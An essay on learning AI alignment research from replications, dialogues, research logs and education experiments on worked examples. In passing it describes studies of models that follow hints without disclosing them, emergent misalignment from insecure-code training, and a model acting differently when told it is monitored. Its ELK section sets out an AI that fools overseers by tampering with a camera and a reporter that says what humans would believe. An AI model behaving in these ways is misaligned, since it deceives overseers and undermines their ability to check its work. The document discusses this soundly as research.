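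Views of the method have changed since then. Anthropic acknowledged that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true features" of the model. In early notes from Google DeepMind, Arthur Conmy and Nanda found that steering a model's output with an anger feature worked better than an existing technique, but their results for weddings were mixed. The DeepMind team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025. Anthropic was still publishing better ways to train them in January of that year, and continued to use them in 2026. Nanda's replication was sound, but it tested whether the method produced interpretable features and couldn't show whether those features would be worth years of work.

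### When a result does not hold

In a LessWrong post, Zephaniah Roe (zroe1) reported that a group of colleagues were having trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. Roe said one popular paper was "mostly false" and that its statistics looked good only when tested in a very specific way. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

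Readers asked which papers Roe meant, but Roe wasn't comfortable naming them. One reader objected that a claim of widespread failure with no examples was no better than noise. This seems right, because nobody could check whether the fault lay in the papers or in the attempts to replicate them. Other readers were more sympathetic, and some offered money. An experienced researcher agreed that many safety papers don't replicate well, but added that many of them replicate in part, and that whether this is a problem depends on what the papers claimed.

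*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* followed in January 2026 with the plan for a replication team. It is much more cautious than the first post. It warns that a team told to find bad papers will always find some, and that influential papers are rarely simply wrong. It predicts that most replications will succeed, with at most a couple of very minor issues. The team would write the code from scratch, following the paper exactly, and then look for weaknesses such as a missing comparison or an effect that appears in only one model.

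A reader again asked for a case where an early replication would have saved other researchers' time. Roe mentioned a Redwood Research paper whose authors had admitted that parts of their first write-up were misleading. This is weak support for a replication team, since the authors made the correction themselves. Another reader thought AI companies probably check the techniques they adopt. Roe doubted it and added that nobody outside the companies would see the results anyway.

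The project, now called Second Look Research, ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 and has published replications with their code. In one of them, Arav Dhoot (2026) tested a finding about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Researchers had added hints to test questions that pointed to wrong answers. Google's Gemini models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. When the hint took some calculation to work out, they rarely followed it, and when they did, they showed the calculation in their reasoning. This is encouraging for people who hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

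Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. Simple hints raised the rate of concealed hint-following by 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, while complex hints raised it by at most 5. Dhoot changed the method by keeping only questions that the model could usually answer without a hint, which roughly halved how often one Gemini model followed complex hints. But Dhoot also ran the test without this filter and got close to the original figure. This is good practice because it shows readers that the filter caused the difference.

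Another replication by the fellowship found that an effect first reported in Anthropic's models also appears in 14 open models, including very small ones. Both replications support and extend the original results, so they don't bear out Roe's first complaint, but they do suggest that Roe's time estimate was too low. The group ran into incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the papers, and found that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering.

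A failed replication by one person is even harder to interpret. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes an attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause. The replicator used a cheaper training method and 6,000 examples. The model started answering in code where it shouldn't have, but the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. The replicator suggests that the effect may depend on the training method, but something may also have gone wrong. Another researcher did reproduce the effect, even after removing one conspicuous kind of example from the training data, but mentioned this only in a comment on Twitter, so a learner searching for replications could easily find only the failed one.

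Other replicators reproduce the published numbers but dispute the explanation. Anthropic had reported that its models can sometimes detect a change that researchers make to their activations. In *Introspection or confusion?*, a newcomer to interpretability easily reproduced the effect in small models, but argued that the change was just confusing them. *Replication of Koorndijk (2025)* concludes that a model that behaved differently when told it was being monitored was probably reacting to particular words, not planning to deceive anyone. These replicators had to think of another explanation and a way to test it, so they got more practice in research judgment than someone who only reproduces a figure.

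### How to carry one out

Rahtz advises picking a paper whose method has few components, and using an existing reinforcement learning program if the project needs one. The paper also has to give enough detail, which is worth checking early. One participant in a five-week project course wanted to replicate a study of poems used to attack language models, but the paper didn't explain enough and the participant had to switch to another. Money is less of an obstacle than it was for Rahtz. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has given grants, typically of a few hundred dollars each, for work that includes replications.

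Learners should predict each result before they see it. They can cover the paper's figures on a first reading, or predict something the paper doesn't report, such as what will happen with half the training data. Before starting a run, Rahtz would ask himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had already failed, fixed the most likely cause, and asked again.

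The first target should be the smallest result that can be checked on its own. For Othello-GPT, that might be how often the network picks an illegal move, followed by a probe for empty squares, the easiest kind of probe to get right. Inventing an easier task as a warm-up is risky. Rahtz found that a home-made task can have design flaws that are hard to see, and then there is no published answer to compare with.

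Every discrepancy belongs in the log, including small ones and ones that seem to help. Rahtz ignored a slight, unexplained slowdown in his program and so missed a bug for several months. Near the end, correcting a mistake in how he had applied dropout completely broke training. An entry needs only the expected result, the actual one and a first guess at the reason.

If a discrepancy remains after a day or two of checking, it is time to ask the paper's authors. A specific question with a plot attached is more likely to get an answer than a message saying the method doesn't work. Anthropic's researchers told Nanda that it was important not to train on many tokens from the same text at once. The laser builders could get this kind of detail only by visiting or telephoning a working laboratory.

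The write-up should focus on what differs from the original paper, which readers already have. For an unexplained failure, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* recommends describing what was done and what else was tried, then saying that the cause is unknown. The team also plans to attach the original authors' comments where the two sides can't agree. Successful replications should get a short post too, so that people can find more than the failures.

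Coding agents can now do much of this work, so learners have to decide how much to delegate. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* that, in social science, people working with AI were better than AI-led teams at assessing whether results could be reproduced, but no better than human-only teams. AI systems improve quickly, so that ranking may not last. For a learner, though, the finished replication matters less than the practice. It makes sense to let an agent set up the software and draw the plots, but to write the central experiment by hand and to guess the cause of each bug before asking the agent.

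### Execution, doubt and choosing a problem

Rahtz felt that he had become a much better engineer but not a much better researcher, which was what he had really wanted. He thought the harder part of research was finding ideas that are interesting, concrete and feasible. Someone replicating a paper starts with such an idea.

Replication may teach the wrong lesson about when to give up. Rahtz could reasonably spend two months on a bug because he knew the method had worked for someone else. In original research, the idea itself may not work, and the same persistence would waste those two months. Replication does teach researchers to doubt, though. After seeing an accurate reward predictor produce useless rewards, Rahtz had good reason to ask what problems he might miss by relying on an accuracy figure.

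Rahtz suggests that people who want to improve at both engineering and research find an interesting paper with clean code and try to extend it. The Othello newcomer did something similar, and learned most about choosing problems after finishing the replication, when the first question proved too broad and had to be narrowed to one they could answer in two days.

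## Showing theoretical and conceptual work

A recording of someone doing conceptual work on alignment would mostly show a person staring at a whiteboard, and the important idea might come three weeks later on a walk. Because the work is about systems that nobody has built yet, the researcher can't check that idea against published numbers, as someone replicating a paper can, and usually can't test it with an experiment either.

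*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives some idea of what this is like. Bird Concept and Raemon (both usernames) question Kwa about the year he spent, partly full-time, on a small team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team began by asking how an AI system's abilities might suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe, and ended up studying idealised goal-directed reasoning. They usually examined a problem for a few days to a few months, then dropped it because they decided it was intractable or not what they really wanted. Kwa felt they learned very little from the directions they dropped.

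Their mentor, Nate Soares, talked to them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Peter Barnett, another member, thought they often lost months on work that Soares didn't find promising. An outside researcher who later discussed the project with them pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

Jeremy Gillen, another member of the team, was less disappointed. Gillen agreed that they had failed to solve any part of alignment, but had learned more in those six months than in any other part of life. Gillen thought that turning vague confusion into concrete problems was the skill they were there to learn, and gave an example. Gillen wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant, and sketched one. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to collect evidence. To fix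 that, they had to let the agent model its own future planning, which caused further problems. They patched a few and discovered nothing new to the field, but Gillen came to understand why earlier researchers had worked on such questions.

### A builder and a breaker

Gillen's team proposed something specific and looked for where it failed, which was the nearest thing they had to an experiment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned this process into a format. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents work on one problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it would fail.

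In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan the AI considers, a part called the predictor predicts the video the camera will record. People judge these videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good. A plan too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor must in some sense contain the fact that the camera is no longer showing the room, or it couldn't have predicted the picture so well. The problem is how to train the AI to report such information to people.

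The builder starts with the obvious idea of adding a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal workings. The builder would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest about harder ones.

The breaker replies by describing two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, they would answer as follows:

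| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, and people can tell | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, but the video looks normal | no | yes |

Training uses only scenes like the first two, where the reporters agree, so it might produce either one. If people mislabel any scenes, training will favour the simulator, which copies their mistakes.

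The builder therefore needs scenes in which a viewer would be wrong but somebody knows the truth. In the next proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the viewer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a far more thorough person, who checks all 100. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but fails when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

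So the builder tries to extend what humans know, using AI assistants to help them do science. The breaker grants that the assistants are honest and competent, but objects that this approach may be too expensive. Training can find patterns that predict well whether or not anyone could explain them, so a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might be far more expensive to train than one that just predicts the shape. If honest systems are that much more expensive, developers will be tempted to do without honesty. In a further round, the builder has people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and the breaker replies that this model may contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

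By now the difficulty has moved from choosing training scenes to matching the AI's concepts with human ones, and the builder starts looking for ways to penalise the simulator directly. One idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft takes place, whereas the simulator needs to know how the video will look. The breaker then imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The tampering settles what people will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen, so the simulator can answer before the direct translator.

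These cases are far-fetched on purpose. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) says he wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out. He points out that it is often easier to think of one story in which a method fails than to work out how the method will behave in practice. A story counts against a method unless it contradicts itself or something he knows about the world, which he checks by adding detail. In one of his stories, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The added detail shows that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate. Christiano allows himself "a temporary sigh of relief" and then repairs the story. The AI could reason more roughly about some things and still use concepts that people don't share, which is enough to cause the same problem.

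This check can show that a failure story is incoherent, but not that the failure is likely. The same person may also play both builder and breaker, and then decide which has won. Many machine learning researchers doubt whether such work has good feedback, according to Christiano and colleagues, who share many of these concerns. They respond that they use only proposals and counterexamples they think they could make precise, and treat it as a failure when they try and can't.

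The game is also partly a reconstruction made to teach. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, recommends the report as the clearest way to understand the organisation's problems and methods. The report's main text starts with the simplest proposal and shows how it fails, which leads the reader to the problem of mismatched concepts. According to a short aside in the report, Christiano reached that problem differently. He began with a more ominous case, in which training produces a capable AI with aims of its own, and met the problem while looking for ways to learn what such an AI knows without creating one.

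The real rounds didn't end so cleanly either. In the comments on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled that people had raised an objection to one of Christiano's earlier methods around 2016, and asked why it had only later seemed serious enough to make him look for another. Christiano replied that he could probably always have told a story about how that method might fail, but until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. A learner who knew only the game might not realize that an expert may carry on for years with a good counterexample unanswered.

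The tidying makes the report much better for practice, because readers can stop after each proposal and try to break it themselves. That would be hard with a transcript of months of meetings. But they don't see how long each round took or how anyone thought of the thief who tampers first. The breaker also wins nearly every round, though the authors admit that some of the later counterexamples are weak. A few pages of rejected counterexamples would help, because a beginner's first attempts will mostly be bad and the report has little to compare them with.

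The report does contain forecasts that nobody could revise in hindsight. In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the overall outlook. Other researchers have since worked on the problem, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such project.

### Answering someone else's questions

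An imaginary breaker knows only what its inventor knows, so it helps to have a real one. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a written conversation that began when Oliver Habryka was evaluating Wentworth's grant application and wanted to understand the research first. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduces Wentworth as an independent alignment researcher who focuses on formalising abstraction.

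Wentworth's latest result concerns the same mismatch of concepts that troubled the builder. Suppose two systems make identical predictions but use different concepts internally. He wants to know when a concept in one must also be present in the other. His standard example is the temperature of a gas, which meets two conditions. Once you know the temperature, measuring one part of the gas gives you almost no further information about a distant part, and you can estimate the temperature from any small part. It follows that if another system uses some internal quantity to account for everything distant parts of the gas have in common, you can calculate the temperature from that quantity. If results like this apply to AI, people might be able to find some of their own concepts inside a system and expect to find them in its successors too.

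Habryka restated this in his own words, then noticed that the other system might not have any such quantity, since it could be a huge lookup table of answers worked out in advance. Wentworth said that was exactly right. He had reasons to expect AI systems to have such quantities, but called that a separate story. He had already stated the assumption by beginning the result with "suppose", but readers can easily miss that word in an essay. The lookup table gives them a concrete case where the assumption is false.

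A second question exposed a condition that really was too weak. Wentworth had said that it must be possible to estimate the concept with any one part of the data left out. The typical oak genome qualifies, because a few trees are enough to estimate it. Habryka then imagined carving a social security number into two oaks. Whichever tree you leave out, the other still has the number, so "the oak genome plus this number" also qualifies, though the number has nothing to do with being an oak. Wentworth answered that they would typically want a stronger requirement, such as the estimate surviving the loss of more than one tree, and that if you carved the number into enough oaks, it would become part of the concept. This unplanned round of builder and breaker shows readers why the condition needs to be stronger, which an essay might not have explained.

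Wentworth said that fewer than half a dozen people had usefully identified technical problems in his work, and that he hoped building products would give him better feedback than comments did. One reader had trouble connecting the research to anything real, which may explain why Wentworth wanted another way to test it.

The conversation fairly records Wentworth explaining a result he already had, but it doesn't show the research that led to it. Habryka asked for a rough proof, then moved on to broader questions, so readers never see one. Another reader found the format "super frustrating" and wanted a summary. A dialogue also covers only what the participants choose to ask about. A reader of *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a dialogue about the theory of goal-directed systems, complained that the participants discussed mentorship and grants but not the technical problems.

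Some published dialogues are further from the original conversation. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* combines a public debate with a private conversation from the next morning, uses invented concrete examples on Wentworth's side, and puts everything into one voice. It discloses these changes at the top and reports that Wentworth did not feel importantly misrepresented. Readers can therefore trust it as an account of the disagreement, but they can't use it to learn how Wentworth comes up with examples.

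The conversation with Kwa is messier and shows more. His teammates disagree with him in the same document, so readers don't have to rely on one person's account of the year. One commenter later changed his mind about the history of physics, but left his original claim in place and noted the change beside it.

It also contains some of the best evidence on whether one person can pass this kind of judgment on to another. Kwa describes Soares's method as starting from two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it isn't, and working through concrete cases until the conflict goes away. The team practised on free will. A driver passing a cliff feels able to swerve off it, yet in a deterministic universe the driver could not have done so. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". He felt more competent at working through cases but never learned to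 find the conflicting intuitions, and when teammates described theirs, he found them either foolish or impossible to understand. Vivek Hebbar, another member, suggested that a problem nobody has formalised may depend on a particular intuition, so one person can work on the problem without being able to hand it to anyone else.

Barnett was more positive, and could now imagine how Soares would see a proposal and say why it would fail. The team members had direct access to their expert, though less than they wanted, and still gained very different amounts of this skill. A learner who has only a published dialogue should probably expect to gain less.

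### Mathematics in real time

Mathematicians are better placed to show their search for an answer, because they can check a proof once they have one. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, records himself working on problems. Such recordings are rare. Learning Subwiki's undated page *Live math video* lists similar videos for programming but says there don't seem to be any for mathematics. One of Gowers's series spends six videos of about an hour each on a single problem in elementary geometry that looks easy but is very hard. The length alone shows that even an expert may not see the answer at once.

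Gowers has a reason to correct the idea of the solitary genius. In the summary of his French talk *Comment découvrir une démonstration pourtant longue et complexe*, he says that the idea is attractive but discourages many people who could have enjoyed mathematics. He also says on his Cambridge home page, *Timothy Gowers*, that he is drawn to problems whose statements he can understand without too much work. Such problems suit an audience because a viewer can start thinking about them almost immediately, whereas Wentworth's readers need several pages of explanation first.

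He has also kept written logs. In July 2014 he typed out his thoughts while solving a problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problem gives an endless increasing list of positive whole numbers, a₀ < a₁ < a₂ < …, and asks for a proof that exactly one n, starting from 1, satisfies

aₙ < (a₀ + a₁ + … + aₙ) / n ≤ aₙ₊₁.

Gowers solved it. He hadn't timed himself, but thought it took at least an hour and a half, the average time that contestants get for each problem. A finished proof takes only a few lines. Define

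dₙ = (a₀ + a₁ + … + aₙ) − n·aₙ.

The left-hand inequality then means that dₙ is positive, and the right-hand one means that dₙ₊₁ is zero or less. The first value, d₁, equals a₀, which is positive. Each step from dₙ to dₙ₊₁ lowers the value by n(aₙ₊₁ − aₙ). A sequence of integers that starts above zero and keeps falling must pass from positive to non-positive exactly once, which proves the result. A reader can check this proof in a couple of minutes, but it doesn't explain why someone would think of defining dₙ. A log can show what the solver tried before finding a useful quantity.

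People can also show their work in much shorter pieces. The University of Adelaide's *Trying maths live on Twitter* (2019) describes posting partial answers to puzzles before having a solution, and replying to mistakes instead of deleting them. The solver can also think quietly between posts, which may help if talking holds back sudden insights.

A much longer public record is the first Polymath project, which Gowers started on his blog in February 2009. It concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a sort of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Each cell of the board is a string of 1s, 2s and 3s. A line is the three cells you get by taking a pattern such as 1x3x and replacing every x with 1, then 2, then 3: 1131, 1232 and 1333. The theorem is that filling any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, always completes a line once the board has enough dimensions. Hillel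 Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof and invited anyone to help in the comments.

Gowers asked people to post small ideas as they had them, even silly ones, and not to work alone for long. After 37 days he announced that the problem was probably solved. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totalling about 170,000 words. They included a school teacher and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist. The proof was correct, and the group published it in 2012 under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

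The comment threads come closest of all these formats to a true record. Participants wrote before they knew the outcome, and their weak suggestions remain alongside the ones that worked. Threads from later projects that stalled, such as one on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, are also online, so readers can see failures too. But the threads leave out whatever people thought between comments. They are also slow to get through, since reading the first project would take about 11 hours at an ordinary speed, without stopping to follow the mathematics.

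Gowers's log and the first Polymath project share a limitation with replications. The solvers knew the statement was true, so it made sense to keep going. Christiano thought the chance that his problem had a solution was about even, and Kwa's team often couldn't tell whether they were working on the right question. Alignment researchers could still use a public thread, which would suit the builder and breaker game well. Strangers could post counterexamples as they thought of them, and the bad ones would stay on the page for beginners to see.

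## What experiments say about learning by watching and reading

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of whether alignment research records make anyone better at research. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have taught people algebra, fault-finding, geometry or programming in different ways and then given everyone the same test. When they assign people to groups at random, a difference in scores probably comes from the teaching. The recollections of Kwa's team can't establish cause in this way, because nobody knows how its members would have developed without Soares.

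Many of these experiments report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the average person in the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Worked examples and beginners

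John Sweller and Graham Cooper ran the classic experiments on worked examples. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), school students practised rearranging equations. One group solved every practice problem. The other alternated between studying a worked solution and solving a similar problem. The students with examples finished practising much sooner. On a test afterwards, they also solved problems of the same types faster and with fewer errors, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

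Sweller's explanation is that searching for a solution interferes with learning. A beginner who has to solve c(a + b) = f for a, with no method to recall, compares the equation with the goal, looks for a step that brings them closer, and keeps track of everything while they try it. They may reach the answer without noticing that the same two steps, dividing by c and subtracting b, solve every equation of this form. A worked example removes the search, so they can attend to the pattern. A newcomer to activation patching who has to choose two inputs, write the code and interpret the plot all at once is in a similar position.

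Later experiments mostly confirm the effect. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies, from primary school to post-secondary education. The average effect size was 0.48, and examples helped both with first learning a skill and with practising it later. Critics have objected that the comparison group usually solves problems without help, which makes it easy to outperform. Later studies found that worked examples were also useful when students already had help from a tutoring program.

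The benefit depends on how much the learner already knows. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies and nearly 6,000 people. People with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support (an effect size of about 0.5), while those with more knowledge learned more from teaching with less support (about 0.43). Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. One explanation is that skilled learners waste attention matching the guidance to what they already know.

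The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an example that resembles an annotated diary. Readers studied extracts from Shakespeare's plays, either without notes or with a modern translation and explanation after each line. The notes helped novices understand the text, but Shakespeare experts did better without them.

So the same record is unlikely to suit everyone. Nanda's routine explanations of his code should help a viewer who has never used the library, but may hold back one who uses it every day. A learner can also be advanced at one part of research and a beginner at another. Experienced programmers moving into alignment may need no help with the code but a lot of help deciding which experiment to run. They would do well to skip the coding in a recorded session and slow down when the researcher is choosing what to do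 next.

### Examples that give the reasons

A typical worked example shows the steps but not why the solver chose them. In *Effects of Process-Oriented Worked Examples on Troubleshooting Transfer Performance*, Van Gog, Paas and Van Merriënboer (2006) tested whether adding the reasons would help. Examples with and without reasons differ in much the same way as an annotated diary and a paper's methods section.

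The participants were 61 male vocational school students, about 17 years old, who knew basic circuit theory but had never looked for faults. Some practised finding the faults in six simulated circuits themselves, while others studied solutions to the same circuits. About half of each group also received the reasoning behind the procedure. This included strategy, such as measuring again after each repair in case there was a second fault, and principles, such as where the break must be when no current flows anywhere in a parallel circuit.

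All the students then had to find faults without help. Those who had studied solutions did better, with effect sizes of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. This held both for circuits like the ones they had practised on and for those with a new structure or a new kind of fault, so these students learned something more general from examples than Sweller and Cooper's had.

| Average test score | Studied solutions | Solved the problems |
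|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of circuit (maximum 3.33) | 2.11 | 1.68 |
| New kinds of circuit or fault (maximum 2) | 1.30 | 1.08 |

Adding the reasons did not significantly improve either score. It made practice harder, raising students' average rating of their mental effort from 4.7 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale. They also reported more effort on the test, when they no longer had the explanations.

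This counts against the idea that a diary must teach more because it explains more, but each of the four groups had only about 15 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The students also had at most three minutes per practice circuit, and those with explanations had much more to read in that time. Van Gog and colleagues suggest that the students may have struggled to connect the long text with the diagram, or that the reasons were too much for beginners to take in alongside the steps. They had hoped to find out by asking students to think aloud, but dropped the idea after four volunteers in a pilot study found it very difficult.

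A follow-up experiment suggests that reading the reasons helps students at first but hinders them later. In the experiment, described in *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples* (Van Gog, 2006), students studied four examples and took a test, then studied four more and took another. On the first test, those who had read the reasons were more efficient, a measure that combines a student's score with the effort they reported. Students who kept reading the reasons were less efficient on the second test than students who had never had them. Those who began with the reasons and then switched to bare steps did not significantly outperform students who had bare steps throughout, so the early advantage did not clearly last.

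This work suggests explaining why at the beginning and stopping once the learner knows. That makes sense for a research technique that comes up repeatedly, such as checking a probe on data it wasn't trained on, but less so for the larger choices in a project. Nanda's reason for changing only the last move of an Othello game was different from his reason for training a probe before checking more neurons, so a reader who understood the first would still need the second explained.

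Van Gog also compared ways of getting those reasons from the person solving the problem. Participants talked while they worked, recalled their thoughts afterwards, or recalled them while watching a replay of their own eye movements, mouse clicks and typing. Unaided recall produced less information about what they had done, why and how than talking during the task. Participants recalled more of their actions and strategies with the replay than without it. This supports having researchers explain their important decisions afterwards, while watching a recording of their work. The less skilled participants seemed to dislike talking while they worked and to prefer the replay.

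### Examples of how to find a proof

In *Using worked examples for ill-structured learning content*, Renkl (2023) groups together skills that, unlike finding a fault in a circuit, have no standard procedure, but that researchers have tried to teach with worked examples. They include finding proofs, carrying out chemistry experiments and learning biology by building models. These skills are closer to research than algebra is, because the learner has to choose what to try.

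A finished geometry proof shows little about how to find one, just as a paper shows little about how a project was done. Mathematics educators have therefore written heuristic worked examples, which include the search for the proof. The solver in the example draws several figures, measures them, guesses what is always true, collects facts that might explain it, and then arranges those facts into a proof. Of the material researchers have tested on students, these examples may be the closest to Gowers's log of his Olympiad problem, although they are much tidier.

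In *Reasoning and proof in geometry*, Reiss, Heinze and colleagues (2008) compared lessons based on these examples with ordinary lessons for about 240 eighth-grade students in Germany. The students who used the examples became better at proving, especially those who had started with a weak understanding of proof. But the ordinary lessons differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from seeing the search.

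*Learning to Prove in Geometry* (Hilbert, Renkl and colleagues, 2008) found that such examples worked best with prompts asking learners to explain the steps to themselves. But the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, which includes this study, found that across mathematics as a whole, examples with such prompts had a smaller benefit than examples without them. One possible reason for the difference is that the decision to draw another figure needs more explanation than a routine algebra step.

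These results are the best evidence that people can learn from a written account of a search. However, the writers already knew the proof and chose a search that would lead to it in one lesson. A real record contains stretches in which nothing works, and the heuristic examples don't show whether reading those stretches would teach readers anything more.

### Why watching can feel like learning

Matuschak doubted that people learn research from explainer videos. Viewers may also think they have learned when they haven't. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) tested this in *Easier Seen Than Done*, with six experiments on 2,225 people. In the first, 1,003 people rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes at the first attempt. Those who had watched the trick 20 times in a one-minute video gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for those who had watched it once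 (effect size 0.5). People who read instructions for a minute were not significantly more confident than people who read them for five seconds.

The next three experiments compared confidence with performance. In each, people watched a short clip of someone succeeding at a task, either once or 20 times. The tasks were throwing a single dart, doing the moonwalk in front of a camera, and tracing a maze on a trackpad with the controls reversed. In the darts experiment, one group predicted their scores and another threw. In the other two, the same people made predictions and did the task.

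| | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts, points out of 100 | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk, rating out of 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Maze, percentage match | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Watching 20 times raised the predictions, with effect sizes of 0.39 to 0.66, but had no significant effect on performance. The small drops in the darts and moonwalk scores could easily be due to chance.

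Kardas and O'Brien looked for the cause in their last two experiments. When they cropped the tablecloth video to hide the performer but not the outcome, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel they had learned much more, so the confidence seems to come from following the performer's actions. In the final experiment, museum visitors watched a juggler 20 times. Some then held the bowling pins for a minute without juggling them, and their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Ratings barely changed among those who instead wrote an explanation of how the juggler did it or read the weight and size of the pins.

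A viewer of a recorded session may make the same mistake. Each step may look manageable as they watch Nanda train a network, make a plot and draw a conclusion, but they don't have to think of the next plot themselves. If they wrongly feel ready to choose a research problem, they may not find out for months, whereas an overconfident dart thrower finds out in a second.

Still, there are good reasons not to apply these results directly. Kardas and O'Brien chose physical skills that people were unlikely to learn from a short clip, and tested only the first attempt. They acknowledge that watching might help people learn faster once they start practising. Their clips also repeated the same flawless performance. They suggest that watching somebody unskilled, or somebody gradually improving, might change people's predictions, but they didn't test this. Nanda's 15 minutes on the loss spikes could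 therefore leave viewers less overconfident than an edited version without them would.

Confidence and skill can also rise together. Van Harsel, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of different sequences of examples and problems on motivation and learning*, compared students who only studied examples with students who only solved problems. After a short training phase, those who studied examples scored higher on the test and felt more competent. A worked example contains most of what the learner needs for the test, while a video of a dart throw doesn't show how hard to throw or when to let go. A recorded research session is probably somewhere in between, since it can show how to set up a probe but shows much less of how the researcher came to think of using one at that moment.

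### Other people's failures

Several kinds of process record contain dead ends, which their writers hope readers can learn from. Manu Kapur tested something similar in *Comparing Learning From Productive Failure and Vicarious Failure* (2014), with 136 eighth-grade students at two schools in Singapore. One group tried to solve a problem about how much a set of numbers varies before learning the standard measure. Their solutions were all wrong or incomplete. The other group studied and evaluated those solutions without attempting the problem first. Then both groups received the same lesson.

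The two groups did about equally well on routine calculations. But the students who had made their own attempts did better on questions about the underlying idea and on new kinds of problems, after Kapur adjusted for earlier differences in ability. They also reported more mental effort and more curiosity about the correct solution. Perhaps students who have failed at a problem know exactly what they couldn't do and listen for it in the lesson.

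Another of Kapur's experiments, in *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), is more encouraging for readers of diaries. It added a group that had the lesson before solving problems. The students who began with other people's failed solutions understood the idea better than this group, but no better than the students who had tried for themselves. So studying someone else's failures can be useful preparation for a good explanation. In both experiments, the students got that explanation soon afterwards, whereas readers of an unfinished notebook don't get one.

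Research on shorter examples finds only a small benefit from including errors. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combines 177 effect sizes from 42 papers. Students who studied examples containing errors did slightly better than students who studied correct examples or solved problems. The average effect size was 0.136, which means the average student who studied errors would outscore about 55% of the comparison group. The benefit was larger when the material explained the errors or prompted students to explain them. In the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, which covers only mathematics, correct examples alone had a larger effect than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two.

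This suggests that a dead end is worth including mainly when the writer explains what was wrong with it. MadHatter's comment about "max" and "min" may therefore have made Nanda's 15 minutes of confusion much more instructive. But unlike textbook errors, which have known corrections, the most interesting dead ends in research are often ones nobody can explain. For example, Newgas still doesn't know whether the idea of adjusting how "uppercase" an instruction looks was wrong or just needed a better method.

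### Live coding and finished code

Programming teachers have come closest to testing a recorded session against a finished product. In live coding, the teacher writes a program in front of the class, thinking aloud and fixing mistakes. The alternative is to explain finished code. Teachers often recommend live coding because it lets students see how a program develops.

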